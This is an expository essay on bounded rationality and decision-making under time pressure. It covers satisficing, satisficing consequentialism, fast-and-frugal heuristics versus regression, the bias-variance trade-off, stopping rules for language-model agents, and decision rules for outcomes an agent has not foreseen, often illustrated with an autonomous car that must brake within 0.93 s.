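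The economist Reinhard Selten developed a theory of how agents with several goals raise and lower their aspiration levels, but he acknowledged that it doesn't explain where the first levels come from. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) revisits a 2009 test of the theory by Rosenfeld and Kraus, who studied 98 software agents written by students, 41 for a shopping search and 57 for a monopoly problem. The students had unlimited computing power, and their grades depended on how well the agents performed, yet none programmed the exact optimum. For the shopping search, the exact price limit was 789.20, and the few students who searched on price alone used round figures such as 800. In each task, about three quarters of the agents dealt with the most urgent goal first, stopped at a satisfactory value and lowered their targets when they could not reach them.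 These counts are evidence of how people design agents, but they don't show whether the exact solution would have performed much better.

### Dennett's 250,000 applications

In his 1986 lecture *The Moral First Aid Manual*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a philosophy department that must award a twelve-year fellowship to the most promising graduate student in the country. It receives 250,000 valid applications by the deadline, each with a long dossier, and every applicant has a right to equal consideration. Reading the dossiers for ten minutes each would take more than 40,000 hours. A proper evaluation would keep the department from teaching and use up the award money.

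When Dennett put the problem to colleagues, they tended to settle on some mixture of crude cuts, a lottery and a final vote. He found five phases in the process:

1. The department cannot consider everything in the time available, even though all the information is in the dossiers.
2. It cuts the list with second-rate rules that are quick to apply, such as grade average, number of philosophy courses or even the weight of the dossier.
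3. It holds a lottery among the remaining applicants, which gives up control over part of the decision but leaves the department responsible for the result.
4. A committee reads the last 50 or 100 dossiers carefully and votes, in order to get a presentable result out of a rough process.
5. People point out afterwards that the department could have used better rules or read more dossiers, and it lets the decision stand.

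Dennett calls this satisficing, and he thinks the people who meet to design the procedure do it too, both as a group and in their own thinking. He uses the word broadly, since the committee compares finalists instead of taking the first good one. Gigerenzer notes that Simon used the term both for taking the first good-enough option and for simple strategies in general.

The procedure will almost always select a very good candidate if the committee can recognise quality. Even without the crude cuts, a lottery that leaves 100 finalists has a 99.4 percent chance of including someone from the top 5 percent of applicants, though only one chance in 2,500 of including the best. Dennett concedes that some losing applicants could still convince a jury that they were better than the winner.

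He also warns against treating "the best we could do" as if it meant the best possible. He calls this the Panglossian slide, after Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who declares that we live in the best of all possible worlds. When we say "the best we could do", we take as fixed some constraints that earlier choices could have changed. Once the applications had arrived, the department could not reduce their number, but it could have set tighter entry conditions when it announced the award. A car's software may likewise choose the best plan it can find in 0.93 s, but the car might have done better if its makers had chosen different sensors or a different processor.

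### Good enough as a moral standard

The department accepts a good candidate because it has no time to find the best one. Some philosophers go further and claim that a good-enough outcome can make an act right even when the agent knows of a better option. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. It usually requires the act with the best consequences, so an evening at the cinema is wrong whenever the same time and money could do more good elsewhere. In 1984 Michael Slote proposed *satisficing consequentialism*, on which an act is right if its consequences are good enough.

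In one of Slote's examples, a hotel manager finds a poor family stranded outside in a broken-down car. She offers them, for free, the first cabin on her list that is large enough and in good repair, without checking whether a better one is empty. In another, a dying warrior may have any wish granted for his family and asks only that they be comfortably off. Slote thought that neither does anything wrong. The manager's choice is easy to defend without his theory, because checking the whole list would keep the family waiting. The warrior could have asked for more just as easily, so his case is the proper test of whether a good-enough option can be right when a better one is available.

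Philip Pettit replied in the same symposium that satisficing makes sense as a strategy when looking further takes time or effort. But if the agent already sees a better option that is no harder to get, any reason for choosing the good one is a stronger reason for choosing the better one. A defender of Slote can answer that the warrior wants only enough for his family. That may explain why his choice is not foolish, but not why the family's further good should count for nothing morally.

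Ben Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, formulated several versions of the theory and argued that all of them permit an agent to produce a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose a flood gate is about to close automatically and save ten people, and that saving eight counts as good enough. The simplest version of the theory permits someone to jam the gate so that it saves only eight.

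Some satisficers try to rule out such cases by allowing less than the best only when the best would require a personal sacrifice. Bradley argues that this fails too, in part because the best act may require a great sacrifice while two lesser acts require none. The agent may then be excused from the best act but still has no excuse for choosing the worse of the other two. Later versions of the theory set the threshold on effort, so that an agent must try hard enough and then do the most good that this much effort allows. These versions forbid jamming the gate, though critics have found other cases in which they seem to permit too much.

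Bradley's objection is strong against "good enough" as a criterion of rightness, but it has little force against satisficing as a decision procedure. The person at the gate knows that a better outcome is coming and has to act to prevent it, whereas a hurried agent stops searching because it has found nothing better and further search uses up time. A consequentialist who believes that only the best act is right can still recommend satisficing, since it may lead to better results than a longer search.

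But the procedure can produce a similar result by accident. An agent that considers only ways of intervening, and takes the first one that saves eight people, may interfere when leaving the gate alone would have saved ten. It can avoid this mistake by considering doing nothing before it considers any intervention. When the agent already has several options, it should take the best of them, as Simon's seller does with offers that arrive on the same day.

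### Thresholds and stopping in language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduced SITAlign, a method that guides a language model's choice of words as it writes a reply. It maximizes one measure of the reply, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach set thresholds. Simon's procedure would take the first good-enough reply, whereas SITAlign uses aspiration levels only for the secondary goals.

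The researchers tested whether a threshold made sense by generating replies with a 7-billion-parameter model and scoring their harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the replies scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. With a threshold for harmlessness, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness, also judged by GPT-4, was 22.3 percent better than that of MOD, a method that maximises a weighted combination of goals. With a threshold for humour instead, the improvement was about 10 percent. MOD scored higher on harmlessness. Raising SITAlign's threshold reduced helpfulness, and beyond a certain point it barely improved harmlessness.

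SITAlign's threshold applies to the expected score, so an individual reply can still fall below it. That may be acceptable for humour but is a serious weakness for a safety requirement. SITAlign also does little for an agent short of time, because it takes more computation than ordinary text generation. At every step, it examines ten possible next tokens and samples continuations of each to estimate how the finished reply would score.

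Language-model agents that search for evidence face a problem closer to Simon's because they must judge when they have found enough. *HALT* (2026) adds a separate model that checks whether the evidence meets a set criterion. This safely cut unnecessary searching by a 3-billion-parameter agent. A 7-billion-parameter agent instead stopped too early, before its evidence met the criterion, on 51, 64 and 79 percent of the questions in three datasets.

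A standard for "good enough" helps only if the agent acts on its own assessment of the evidence. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) showed, mainly with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, that agents often kept searching after judging their search results useless. They stopped indiscriminately when told they could stop, and at the deadline when given a budget. Several models succeeded at least as often with a stated budget as under an enforced stopping rule, so a high success rate does not show that an agent stops because it has found enough.

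## When do simple rules do better than calculation?

Satisficing shortens the search for options, but the agent still has to judge how good each option is. A *heuristic*, a simple rule for choosing that ignores some of the available information, can speed up that judgement too. Since the 1970s, researchers have found in tests that some heuristics predict better than methods that use all the evidence, even when time and information are freely available. Many researchers had assumed that heuristics give up accuracy to save effort.

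### Three rules and a drone

Suppose a drone with a failing battery must land in one of two fields and can check four cues, or pieces of evidence, about each. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Cue | Validity | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power lines | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| Level ground | 0.80 | yes | no |
| Short grass | 0.70 | no | yes |
| No animals | 0.65 | no | yes |

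A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs it tells apart. If the power-line cue separated 20 past pairs of fields and pointed to the safer one 18 times, its validity is 0.90. *Take-the-best*, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996, has three steps:

1. The agent checks the cues in order of validity.
2. It stops at the first cue that favours one option over the other.
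3. It chooses that option and ignores the remaining cues.

Neither field has power lines, so the drone goes on to the second cue. Only field A is level, so the drone lands there without checking for long grass or animals.

*Tallying* ignores the validities and counts the cues in favour of each option. Field B has three and field A has two, so a drone that tallies lands in B. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) points out that one large difference cannot dominate a tally. This protects the agent against outlying measurements, but it also gives a cliff edge no more weight than long grass.

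A *fast-and-frugal tree* sorts a single option into a class. The agent asks yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and at least one answer to each question leads directly to a decision. The drone might reject any field with power lines, then any field that slopes, and then accept the field only if it has no animals. Such a tree with ten questions has 11 end points, while a full tree that asks all ten on every path has 1,024. British magistrates appear to decide on bail this way, according to research that Gigerenzer cites.

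Whether a weighted sum of the cues favours A or B depends on the weights. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, field A scores 12 and field B scores 11. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 2, A scores 7 and B scores 8. If each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, as in the first case, later cues can never outweigh an earlier one, so take-the-best always agrees with the weighted sum and saves time without losing accuracy. Take-the-best can also do better than a weighted sum, because an agent seldom knows the right weights and has to estimate them.

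### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the truth and the method's average prediction across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is variation that no method can predict.

Suppose a car's braking rate averages 7 m/s² with a standard deviation of 1 m/s² between stops, and the software has to predict the rate at the next stop. A fixed rule that always predicts 6.5 has a bias of 0.5 and no variance, so its expected squared error is 0.25 + 0 + 1 = 1.25, where the final 1 is the variance between stops. Averaging the rates at past stops has no bias, but its variance is 1 divided by the number of stops. After two stops its error is 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.50, so the fixed rule predicts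 better. The errors are equal after four stops, and after ten the average has the lower error, at 1.10. The fixed rule does well only if its number is close to the true average. If it always predicted 5, its error would be 5.00, and copying the rate from a single past stop would be more accurate.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, illustrate the same effect with a year of London temperatures. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to samples of 30 days. More complex curves matched the sampled days better, but a fairly simple curve, a degree-4 polynomial, best predicted the other days. The complex curves had *overfitted*, matching random variation in the sample as well as the seasonal pattern.

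A simple rule should therefore have its greatest advantage when data are scarce and noisy. For example, Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 optimising models with the rule of dividing money equally among the available funds, using seven investment problems. Unlike the rule, the models used ten years of past returns. Among the 15 strategies, the rule ranked first on one measure of return, second on the amount of trading required and fifth on the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. No model consistently earned more than the rule. Gigerenzer reports that with 50 funds, an optimising model would need about 500 years of data to outperform it.

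### Take-the-best against regression

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran the best-known comparison in 1999, on 20 data sets. In one, the task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Each method learned from part of the data and then predicted the rest. Take-the-best was right 71 percent of the time and tallying 69 percent. Multiple regression, which estimates the best-fitting weight for every cue, was right 68 percent of the time, even though it had the closest fit to the data it learned from. Half of the data sets came from a textbook on regression, so the researchers had not simply chosen problems that suited their own rule.

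The differences in accuracy are small, but take-the-best looked up only 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods. If each cue takes 0.1 s to check, that is 0.24 s instead of 0.77 s, a large difference for a car with 0.93 s to start braking. Take-the-best is faster for a machine mostly because it gathers less evidence, so the time saving disappears if the sensors deliver every cue at once. A computer can add up eight weighted numbers in far less than a millisecond.

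Nick Chater and colleagues (2003) later compared take-the-best with stronger rivals, a neural network and three other learning methods, at judging which of two cities was larger. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the methods learned from up to 40 percent of the cities but fell behind when they learned from more. Chater's team had tested the methods on all the cities, including those used for learning, which rewards overfitting. When Brighton repeated the comparison and tested only on new cities, take-the-best did better at every sample size. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) re-tested the rule in a probabilistic version and found the pattern the variance argument predicts. The rule beat logistic regression on three of four data sets, but regression won on the fourth, which was much larger, except when it had very little of that data to learn from.

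Take-the-best can also do worse than a more complex version of itself. Take-the-best ranks each cue on its own, whereas the "greedy" version recalculates each cue's validity for the pairs that earlier cues failed to separate. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared the two rules in two artificial environments, and take-the-best did better in one and worse in the other, although it had no bias in either. Variance accounted for almost the whole difference both times, so a simpler rule does not always have the lower variance.

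The success of simple rules does not show that ignoring evidence is the best policy. In 2018 Paula Parpart and colleagues proved that take-the-best and tallying are extreme cases of a regression that starts from prior beliefs about the weights. At one extreme the beliefs are so strong that the data cannot change them, and at the other the method is ordinary regression. In their simulations, the best predictions came from versions in between, which gave some of the evidence less influence but did not discard it. Ordinary regression had estimated too much from too little data, and an engineer with time to prepare can correct that without switching to a one-cue rule. The case for take-the-best is strongest when the agent cannot collect all the cues in time, or when nobody has been able to tune anything better.

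### How far does the theory of the second best carry?

Gigerenzer's other argument for simple rules, which does not depend on sample size, is that coming closer to the full calculation need not lead to a better decision. He bases this on the theory of the second best, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's 1956 theorem that if one condition for an optimum fails, meeting more of the others need not help. He is replying to the many philosophers who accept that nobody can compute the best act in practice but say that agents should come as close to the full calculation as they can.

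Correcting one error in a calculation can lead to a worse decision if that error was offsetting another. Suppose braking is worth −2. Swerving carries a 1 percent risk of hitting another car and a 4 percent risk of skidding on ice, each worth −100, so it is really worth −5. The software leaves out the ice but overestimates the risk of hitting another car at 3 percent. It therefore scores swerving at −3 and correctly chooses to brake. If an engineer then corrects the 3 percent to 1 percent, the software scores swerving at −1 and chooses to swerve, even though braking is still better.

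The theorem does not support any particular simple rule, because ignoring a cue also departs from the optimum and can do harm in the same way. In the passage Gigerenzer quotes, removing one obstacle may raise welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged, and an engineer cannot tell from the theorem alone which to expect. The variance argument is more useful, because an engineer can at least use it to identify the conditions that favour simple rules.

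Gigerenzer also concludes that maximisation cannot be a sound "gold standard" in a large world. This is persuasive if he means maximisation as a procedure for making decisions, but it does not follow if he means it as a criterion for judging whether they are right. In the example, the engineer's correction made things worse because swerving had the lower expected utility. Anyone who rejects that standard would need another one to call the correction a mistake.

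### What people do when time is short

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed fire commanders about unusual incidents that had demanded expertise. They found signs that the commander had compared two or more options in fewer than 12 percent of the 156 decision points covered. In over 80 percent, the commander recognised the situation as typical of a kind he knew and took the action that usually went with it. They called this a *recognition-primed decision*. According to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, on Gary Klein's website, the model's most important claim is that the first option experienced people think of can be a plausible one. In Klein's fuller account, a commander with a moment to spare imagines carrying the action out, and changes or drops it if he foresees a problem. This is a form of satisficing in which experience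 brings a good option to mind first.

The commanders described their decisions afterwards, and may have made a quick comparison without noticing it or forgotten it since. The percentages also show only how they decided, not whether comparing options would have produced better results.

Laboratory experiments can measure accuracy directly. In *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* (Lindig-León, Kaur and Braun, 2022), 16 people sorted panels of symbols into two classes within 1, 3 or 5 s. Each panel could contain up to three hidden patterns. The first appeared in 56 percent of class 1 panels and 12 percent of class 2 panels. The second was equally common in both classes, so it did not help. The third appeared in 62 percent of class 1 panels and all class 2 panels. The best strategy is a fast-and-frugal tree: answer "class 1" if the first pattern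 is present; if not, answer "class 2" if the third is present and "class 1" if it is absent. This is correct 80 percent of the time.

With 5 s, people used both informative patterns and were right 64 percent of the time. With 3 s, they were right 62 percent of the time, which was not significantly worse. With 1 s, most relied on the first pattern alone and were right only 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Using the first pattern alone without mistakes would give the right answer in 72 percent of cases (the average of 56 and 88), so dropping the third pattern explains only a small part of their poor results. They probably overlooked the first pattern or answered too late. Even if a rule is good enough for a deadline, an agent may be too slow or error-prone to apply it.

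*Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception* compared people's methods with those of machines. In the first task, people used four visual features to decide which of two stimuli was a "treasure". The model that best fit their choices used all four features when they had 2 s, three when they had 750 ms and two when they had 500 ms. The researchers wrote three rules that dropped features in a similar way and tested them on a data set of car ratings. With three quarters of the full time, all three rules classified cars more accurately than a standard method that used every feature.

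In the second task, only six people searched a virtual room for 30 objects. When each look at a feature cost money, two planning algorithms beat the people on all four performance measures. In fog that cut visibility to about a metre, the planners had trouble moving because they could see too little to plan a route. The researchers then programmed a robot with habits they had observed in the best human searchers. It went to any target it could see. Otherwise it followed a wall, swept the area or wandered at random, and it became less likely to use a method that had found nothing for too long. In the fog, this robot classified more targets than either planner and slightly more than the people did. In a test in real fog, it travelled 6.4 m on average to find all six objects, compared with 8.4 m for a robot that mostly drove straight ahead.

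These results fit the view that calculation works well when the agent can model its problem and badly when it cannot. However, the planners worked out routes between visible targets, and a planner designed to explore might have done better in fog, so the results do not show that calculation is useless there.

### When quick judgement goes wrong

From the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made the case against trusting heuristics, using experiments in which people's quick judgements departed from logic and probability in predictable ways. In one, they asked participants whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but two thirds of the participants chose first place for most of them. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind, and that words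 are easier to think of by their first letter.

Gigerenzer and Brighton object that the five letters are an unfair sample, because most consonants are more common in first position. In a later test with many more letters, neither how easily people remembered words nor how many they remembered predicted their answers. Gigerenzer and Brighton also argue that Kahneman and Tversky's explanations are too vague to test. Researchers have used one of them, "representativeness", to explain both the belief that a run of reds at roulette makes black more likely and the opposite belief about basketball, that a player's run of hits makes another hit more likely.

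Suppose someone is given $50 and must choose between a gamble and a safe option, which is described as letting them "keep $20" or making them "lose $30". The outcome of the safe option is the same either way, but people tend to choose it when the wording mentions gains and to gamble when it mentions losses. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* found that this framing effect was larger when people had to hurry. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at less of the information. In this case, ignoring information made people more susceptible to wording that should not have mattered.

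*Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) disputes Gigerenzer and Brighton's evidence that most people use the simple rules. The dispute matters for psychology, but a designer can adopt an accurate rule whether or not people use it.

Kahneman and Klein, who had drawn opposite lessons from their research, published a joint paper in 2009 on when to trust an expert's intuition. They agreed that the environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and that the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Fire commanders come close to meeting both conditions, but stock pickers and people who forecast distant political events do not. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, so an agent with little time cannot rely on its own confidence to decide whether to trust its intuition.

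Simple rules raise a similar problem, because the agent has to know which one suits its situation. A fielder can catch a ball without calculating its path by running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. But this works only once the ball is high in the air. Before that, he has to run so that the ball's image rises at a constant rate. Take-the-best requires the agent to check cues in a good order. For an agent that does not know the order, Gigerenzer and Brighton recommend checking cues until two point to the same option, which works well if checking each cue takes little time or effort. They admit that nobody fully understands how people choose among such rules.

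The robot in the fog solved this problem by trial and error, dropping a search method after it had failed for a while. A car that must start braking within 0.93 s has no time to detect that its rule is wrong, so its designers have to choose the right rule for the road beforehand.

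## What should an agent do about outcomes it has not thought of?

Designers can fit a rule to the situations they expect, but cars also meet situations that nobody expected. Suppose a car detects something ahead, and its designers have listed three possibilities: harmless debris, a pedestrian, or debris with a cyclist in the next lane. The table gives invented scores for how bad each action would be.

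| Action | Debris | Pedestrian | Debris, cyclist in next lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Swerve | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| Continue | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If the probability of the pedestrian is 0.1 and that of the cyclist is 0.001, swerving has an expected loss of 2.1, braking 3.7 and continuing 10, so the car swerves. If a sensor then picks up a glint that is 50 times as likely when a cyclist is there as when one isn't, the cyclist's probability rises to 0.048. The expected loss of swerving rises to 6.7, and the car brakes instead. But if the designers never thought of cyclists, the glint makes no difference, because evidence cannot raise the probability of an outcome that the software does not represent.

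Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) observe that economists writing about uncertainty have mostly discussed possibilities that people can at least imagine, and have neglected those that nobody thinks of and so nobody can assign a probability to. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson say that an agent is aware of a possibility only if it could take it into account in the decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this definition, early industrialists were unaware of global warming because they lacked the concept, and someone choosing a career is unaware of the health risks if they have simply forgotten them. An agent with 0.93 s to act can do nothing about either kind of unawareness.

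### Cautious rules and the missing cyclist

An agent that distrusts its probabilities can use the *maximin* rule and pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table, the highest cost is 10 for braking and 100 for each of the other actions, so maximin selects braking.

*Minimax regret*, which Savage proposed in 1951, compares each option with the best one available in the same situation. The difference is the option's regret, and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. If there is a pedestrian, swerving is best at 2, so braking has a regret of 8 and continuing a regret of 98. Over all three situations, the largest regret is 8 for braking, 98 for continuing and 100 for swerving, so this rule also selects braking.

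Barry Schwartz, Yakov Ben-Haim and Cliff Dacso recommended a third rule, *robust satisficing*, in 2011. The agent decides what result would be good enough, then takes the option that achieves it over the widest range of circumstances. If the car will accept any loss up to 10, braking is good enough in all three situations, while the other actions are good enough in only two.

If the cyclist is left off the list, the highest cost becomes 2 for swerving, 10 for braking and 100 for continuing, and the largest regrets are 2, 8 and 98. Maximin and minimax regret both switch to swerving, which has a cost of 100 if a cyclist is there. Robust satisficing no longer distinguishes braking from swerving at a limit of 10, and at a limit of 5 it selects swerving. These rules protect an agent that doesn't know which of the listed outcomes will occur, but they don't protect it against outcomes missing from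 the list.

Adding every disaster anyone can imagine creates a different problem, because the rules ignore how unlikely each one is. Suppose we restore the cyclist and add a fourth situation, debris with a lorry close behind, in which the loss is 100 for braking, 2 for swerving and 0 for continuing. All three actions now have a worst loss of 100, so maximin cannot choose among them. Minimax regret selects continuing, whose largest regret is 98 compared with 100 for the others, and the car drives into any pedestrian who is there.

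### Making room for "anything else"

An agent that suspects its list is incomplete can add a *catch-all*, an entry that stands for every outcome it has left out. Suppose the car's list lacks the cyclist but includes a catch-all with a probability of 0.02, and the probabilities of debris and the pedestrian stay in a ratio of nine to one. If the unlisted outcomes are equally bad for braking and swerving, the car still swerves, however bad they are. It brakes only if they are worse for swerving by at least 84 on average. The catch-all can therefore change the choice only if the agent has a reason to think that the unlisted outcomes are worse for one option than for another.

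Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of an entry for all other possibilities, since it would have to grasp the complete set to subtract the ones it has listed. They accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever the agent suspects it has missed and may later be able to describe. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the objection to catch-alls fails and that standard Bayesian theory can treat a discovery as a finer division of possibilities the agent already had. A program can store an "anything else" entry whichever side is right, but somebody has to give it a probability and estimate how bad it would be.

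Steele and Stefánsson would base those figures on experience. Missing outcomes are more likely when the situation is new, or more complex than situations that have produced surprises before. Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker might favour the plan based on all the outcomes she can list but still reject it because unforeseen effects of major technologies have often been harmful. Rejecting it is consistent with maximising expected utility, because the calculation includes the catch-all. Karni and Vierø (2016) also developed a theory in which agents assign utilities to consequences they cannot describe and that may not exist.

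The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can evaluate outcomes they have no experience of, beyond the value they place on discovery itself. Steele and Stefánsson reply that people already include vague outcomes, such as "some unusual road incident", in everyday decisions. Their reply shows that estimating the value of such an outcome makes sense, but not that the estimate will be accurate. In the car's case, if the catch-all has a probability of 0.01, braking comes out better only if the unlisted outcomes are about 168 worse for swerving than for braking. At 0.05, a difference of about 32 is enough. Past surprises will seldom show which probability is right.

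### Changing beliefs after a discovery

When designers do learn of a missing outcome, they have to fit it in among the old ones. The leading proposal is *reverse Bayesianism*, which Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derived from assumptions about how an agent chooses. Their agent maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery, and does not change its preferences among gambles with known odds. It also ranks two acts as before if they differ only in what happens under the old outcomes. It follows that for any two old outcomes s and t with positive probability,

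P(s)/P(t) = P⁺(s)/P⁺(t),

where P⁺ is the probability after the discovery. If debris had a probability of 0.9 and the pedestrian 0.1, and the designers give the newly discovered cyclist 0.02, the old figures shrink to 0.882 and 0.098. Their ratio is still nine to one.

The theorem does not determine how probable the new outcome is. Karni and Vierø answer that ordinary Bayesian theory leaves an agent's initial probabilities open in the same way. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the car's choice depends on the new outcome's probability. With the old ratio fixed, braking is better than swerving only if the cyclist's probability is above about 1.7 percent.

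Discovering a new outcome can also change the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) describes someone who is about to toss a fair coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. Heads and lion each have a probability of 0.5. The person then learns that some coins show Stonehenge instead. If these make up a tenth of all coins, the probability of lion should fall to 0.45 while heads stays at 0.5. Reverse Bayesianism would keep the two equal, at 0.475 each, even though the design on the tails side doesn't affect how often a fair coin lands heads.

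Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction makes the principle defensible. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes instead that agents first revise their set of possibilities and then assign probabilities. On this view, a rule for assigning the probabilities needs a theory of how agents revise the possibilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the original theorem to discoveries that also rule out some of the old outcomes. Richard Pettigrew found that arguments that support the same rule for responding to new evidence support different rules for responding to new possibilities.

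Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule exists for revising probabilities when an agent discovers a new possibility. Someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house may suspect an affair, until another friend suggests that the two are planning his surprise party. An affair then becomes less likely relative to mere friendship, which does not seem irrational. The ratio between the probabilities of the two old outcomes should stay the same only when the discovery has no bearing on which of them is more likely.

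They do propose a rule for agents that expect to make discoveries but whose thinking will not otherwise change. The agent's present probabilities should equal the average of those it expects to have later. Suppose designers expect that, after studying another year of traffic, they will put the chance of an unlisted hazard in the next lane at either 0.01 or 0.05, each equally likely. They should use 0.03 now. If the possible harms are the same as in the cyclist example, that is enough to favour braking. Someone who broke the rule would accept a series of bets that together guaranteed a loss. But the rule does not restrict what designers may predict, so those who expect no surprises can follow it perfectly.

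### Actions that allow for surprises

Steele and Stefánsson compare reasoning about unknown possibilities to defensive driving, in which a driver who cannot see the potholes still drives in a way that limits the damage from hitting one. An agent can do this by preferring actions that it can reverse, that leave a margin for error, or whose effects it understands well. All three considerations favour braking over swerving, even if nobody has thought of the cyclist. The car can release its brakes, slowing down leaves it more room, and its makers have probably tested braking far more than swerving. But they would also favour braking when an unseen lorry is close behind, which could cause a crash.

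Insisting on reversible actions can mean giving up large benefits. In the 1920s, Australians trying to control the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, could keep uprooting it by hand, which they could stop at any time, or release a moth to eat it, which they could not undo. They released the moth, and it eradicated the cactus. A strict preference for reversible actions would have prevented that release. It would also have prevented the 1935 release in Queensland of cane toads, which were meant to eat beetles in the sugar cane and became a lasting pest.

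Being able to reverse an action helps only if the agent learns in time that it should. Karni and Vierø describe how French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The doctors could have removed the bowls on any day, but they did not know that mosquitoes spread yellow fever, and mosquitoes carrying the disease bred in the water. If an unlisted problem has a probability of 0.05 and would cause a loss of 50, being able to reverse reduces the expected loss by 2.5 when the agent always notices the problem in time, but by only 0.5 when it notices one time in five. Some actions also look more reversible than they are. A car that continues towards an obstacle can still brake later, but after 0.93 s it can no longer stop in time.

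Margins do not require the agent to notice anything. At 12 m/s instead of 15, the car would have needed 10.3 m to stop and would have had 1.64 s before it had to brake, instead of 0.93 s. The extra time helps with anything that appears 30 m ahead, including objects the designers never considered. It does not help with a vehicle approaching from behind, and driving more slowly in fast traffic may make a rear collision more likely. The lower speed also makes every trip longer, by 167 s over 10 km, which hardly matters for a delivery van but could kill a patient in an ambulance.

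A long record is evidence that an action has few hidden effects. If a car has made 3,000 emergency stops without an unexpected bad result, we can be 95 percent confident that such results occur less than about once in 1,000 stops. After only 30 swerves without a surprise, the limit is about one in 10. These limits hold only if future conditions resemble past ones, and only for harm that someone would have noticed. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the familiar alternative was to import coal, Europe's most common source of energy. Coal would have been the greater mistake because of its effect on the climate, but nobody considered that effect in the decision, as Steele and Stefánsson point out. Scientists had discovered in the nineteenth century that human activity might change the climate, but few other people knew this until the 1970s, even though coal had been a familiar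 fuel for centuries.

### Rare disasters that a quick search misses

An agent in a hurry can overlook an outcome it knows is possible. Many planning programs save time by simulating only a few possible futures, so they may miss a rare disaster. Agrawal and Danks, in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, illustrate this with a game of Russian roulette, in which a player gains a thrill worth 1 with probability 5/6 and dies, at a value of −1,000,000,000, with probability 1/6. An agent that samples outcomes at their true probabilities will refuse to play only if at least one sample is death. With n samples, the chance of this is 1 − (5/6)ⁿ. Ten samples give 83.85 percent, so the agent would accept the game about one time in six. It needs 51 samples to reach 99.99 percent.

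Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu proposed in 2018 that agents should sample outcomes by importance, so that extreme outcomes are drawn more often than they actually occur. In the simple formula that Agrawal and Danks quote, the chance of drawing an outcome is proportional to its probability multiplied by the distance between its value and the gamble's expected value. If there are two outcomes, with probabilities p and 1 − p and values that differ by D, both products equal p(1 − p)D, so each outcome has a half chance of being drawn, however rare it is. If one of them is death, the chance of missing it in n samples is (1/2)ⁿ, and 14 samples give at least a 99.99 percent chance of drawing it at least once. Ordinary sampling would need 9,206 samples to do the same if death had a probability of one in 1,000.

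The agent must then correct for drawing the disaster too often. In the roulette game it draws death three times as often as death occurs, so it divides the value of each sampled death by three. Even then, a very small sample can make an agent too cautious. Suppose an action gains 1 but has one chance in 1,000 of losing 100. Its expected value is about 0.9, so the agent should take it. If the agent draws only one outcome, it will draw the disaster half the time. The corrected estimate will then be −0.2, and the agent will refuse. With 14 draws it will almost never make this mistake.

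The formula also requires the expected value that the agent is trying to estimate, so the agent has to approximate it. For a car, engineers could do most of this beforehand by identifying the rare events that matter most and making the planner simulate them more often. They cannot do this for a cyclist who is missing from the model.

### Consequences too distant to foresee

Almost every act also has effects that continue long after any planner stops calculating. Dennett gives the example of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A planner who had foreseen that some course of action would lead to the meltdown with probability p would still have had to decide how good or bad the meltdown would be. Speaking seven years after the accident, Dennett thought that nobody could yet say whether it had been good or bad overall, and that waiting longer might not settle the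 question. The accident may have prevented worse ones by making operators more careful, or harmed people's health by making countries burn more coal.

A chess program can also misjudge a position by stopping its search too early, but a chess game ends, and the program can work backwards from a checkmate to the moves that led there. Dennett objects that "there is no checkmate in life". Chess programs also, as a rule, search a few moves past any exchange of pieces, until the position is quiet. Dennett thinks life has no comparable rule that deserves trust, so any limit on how far ahead an agent looks will be arbitrary.

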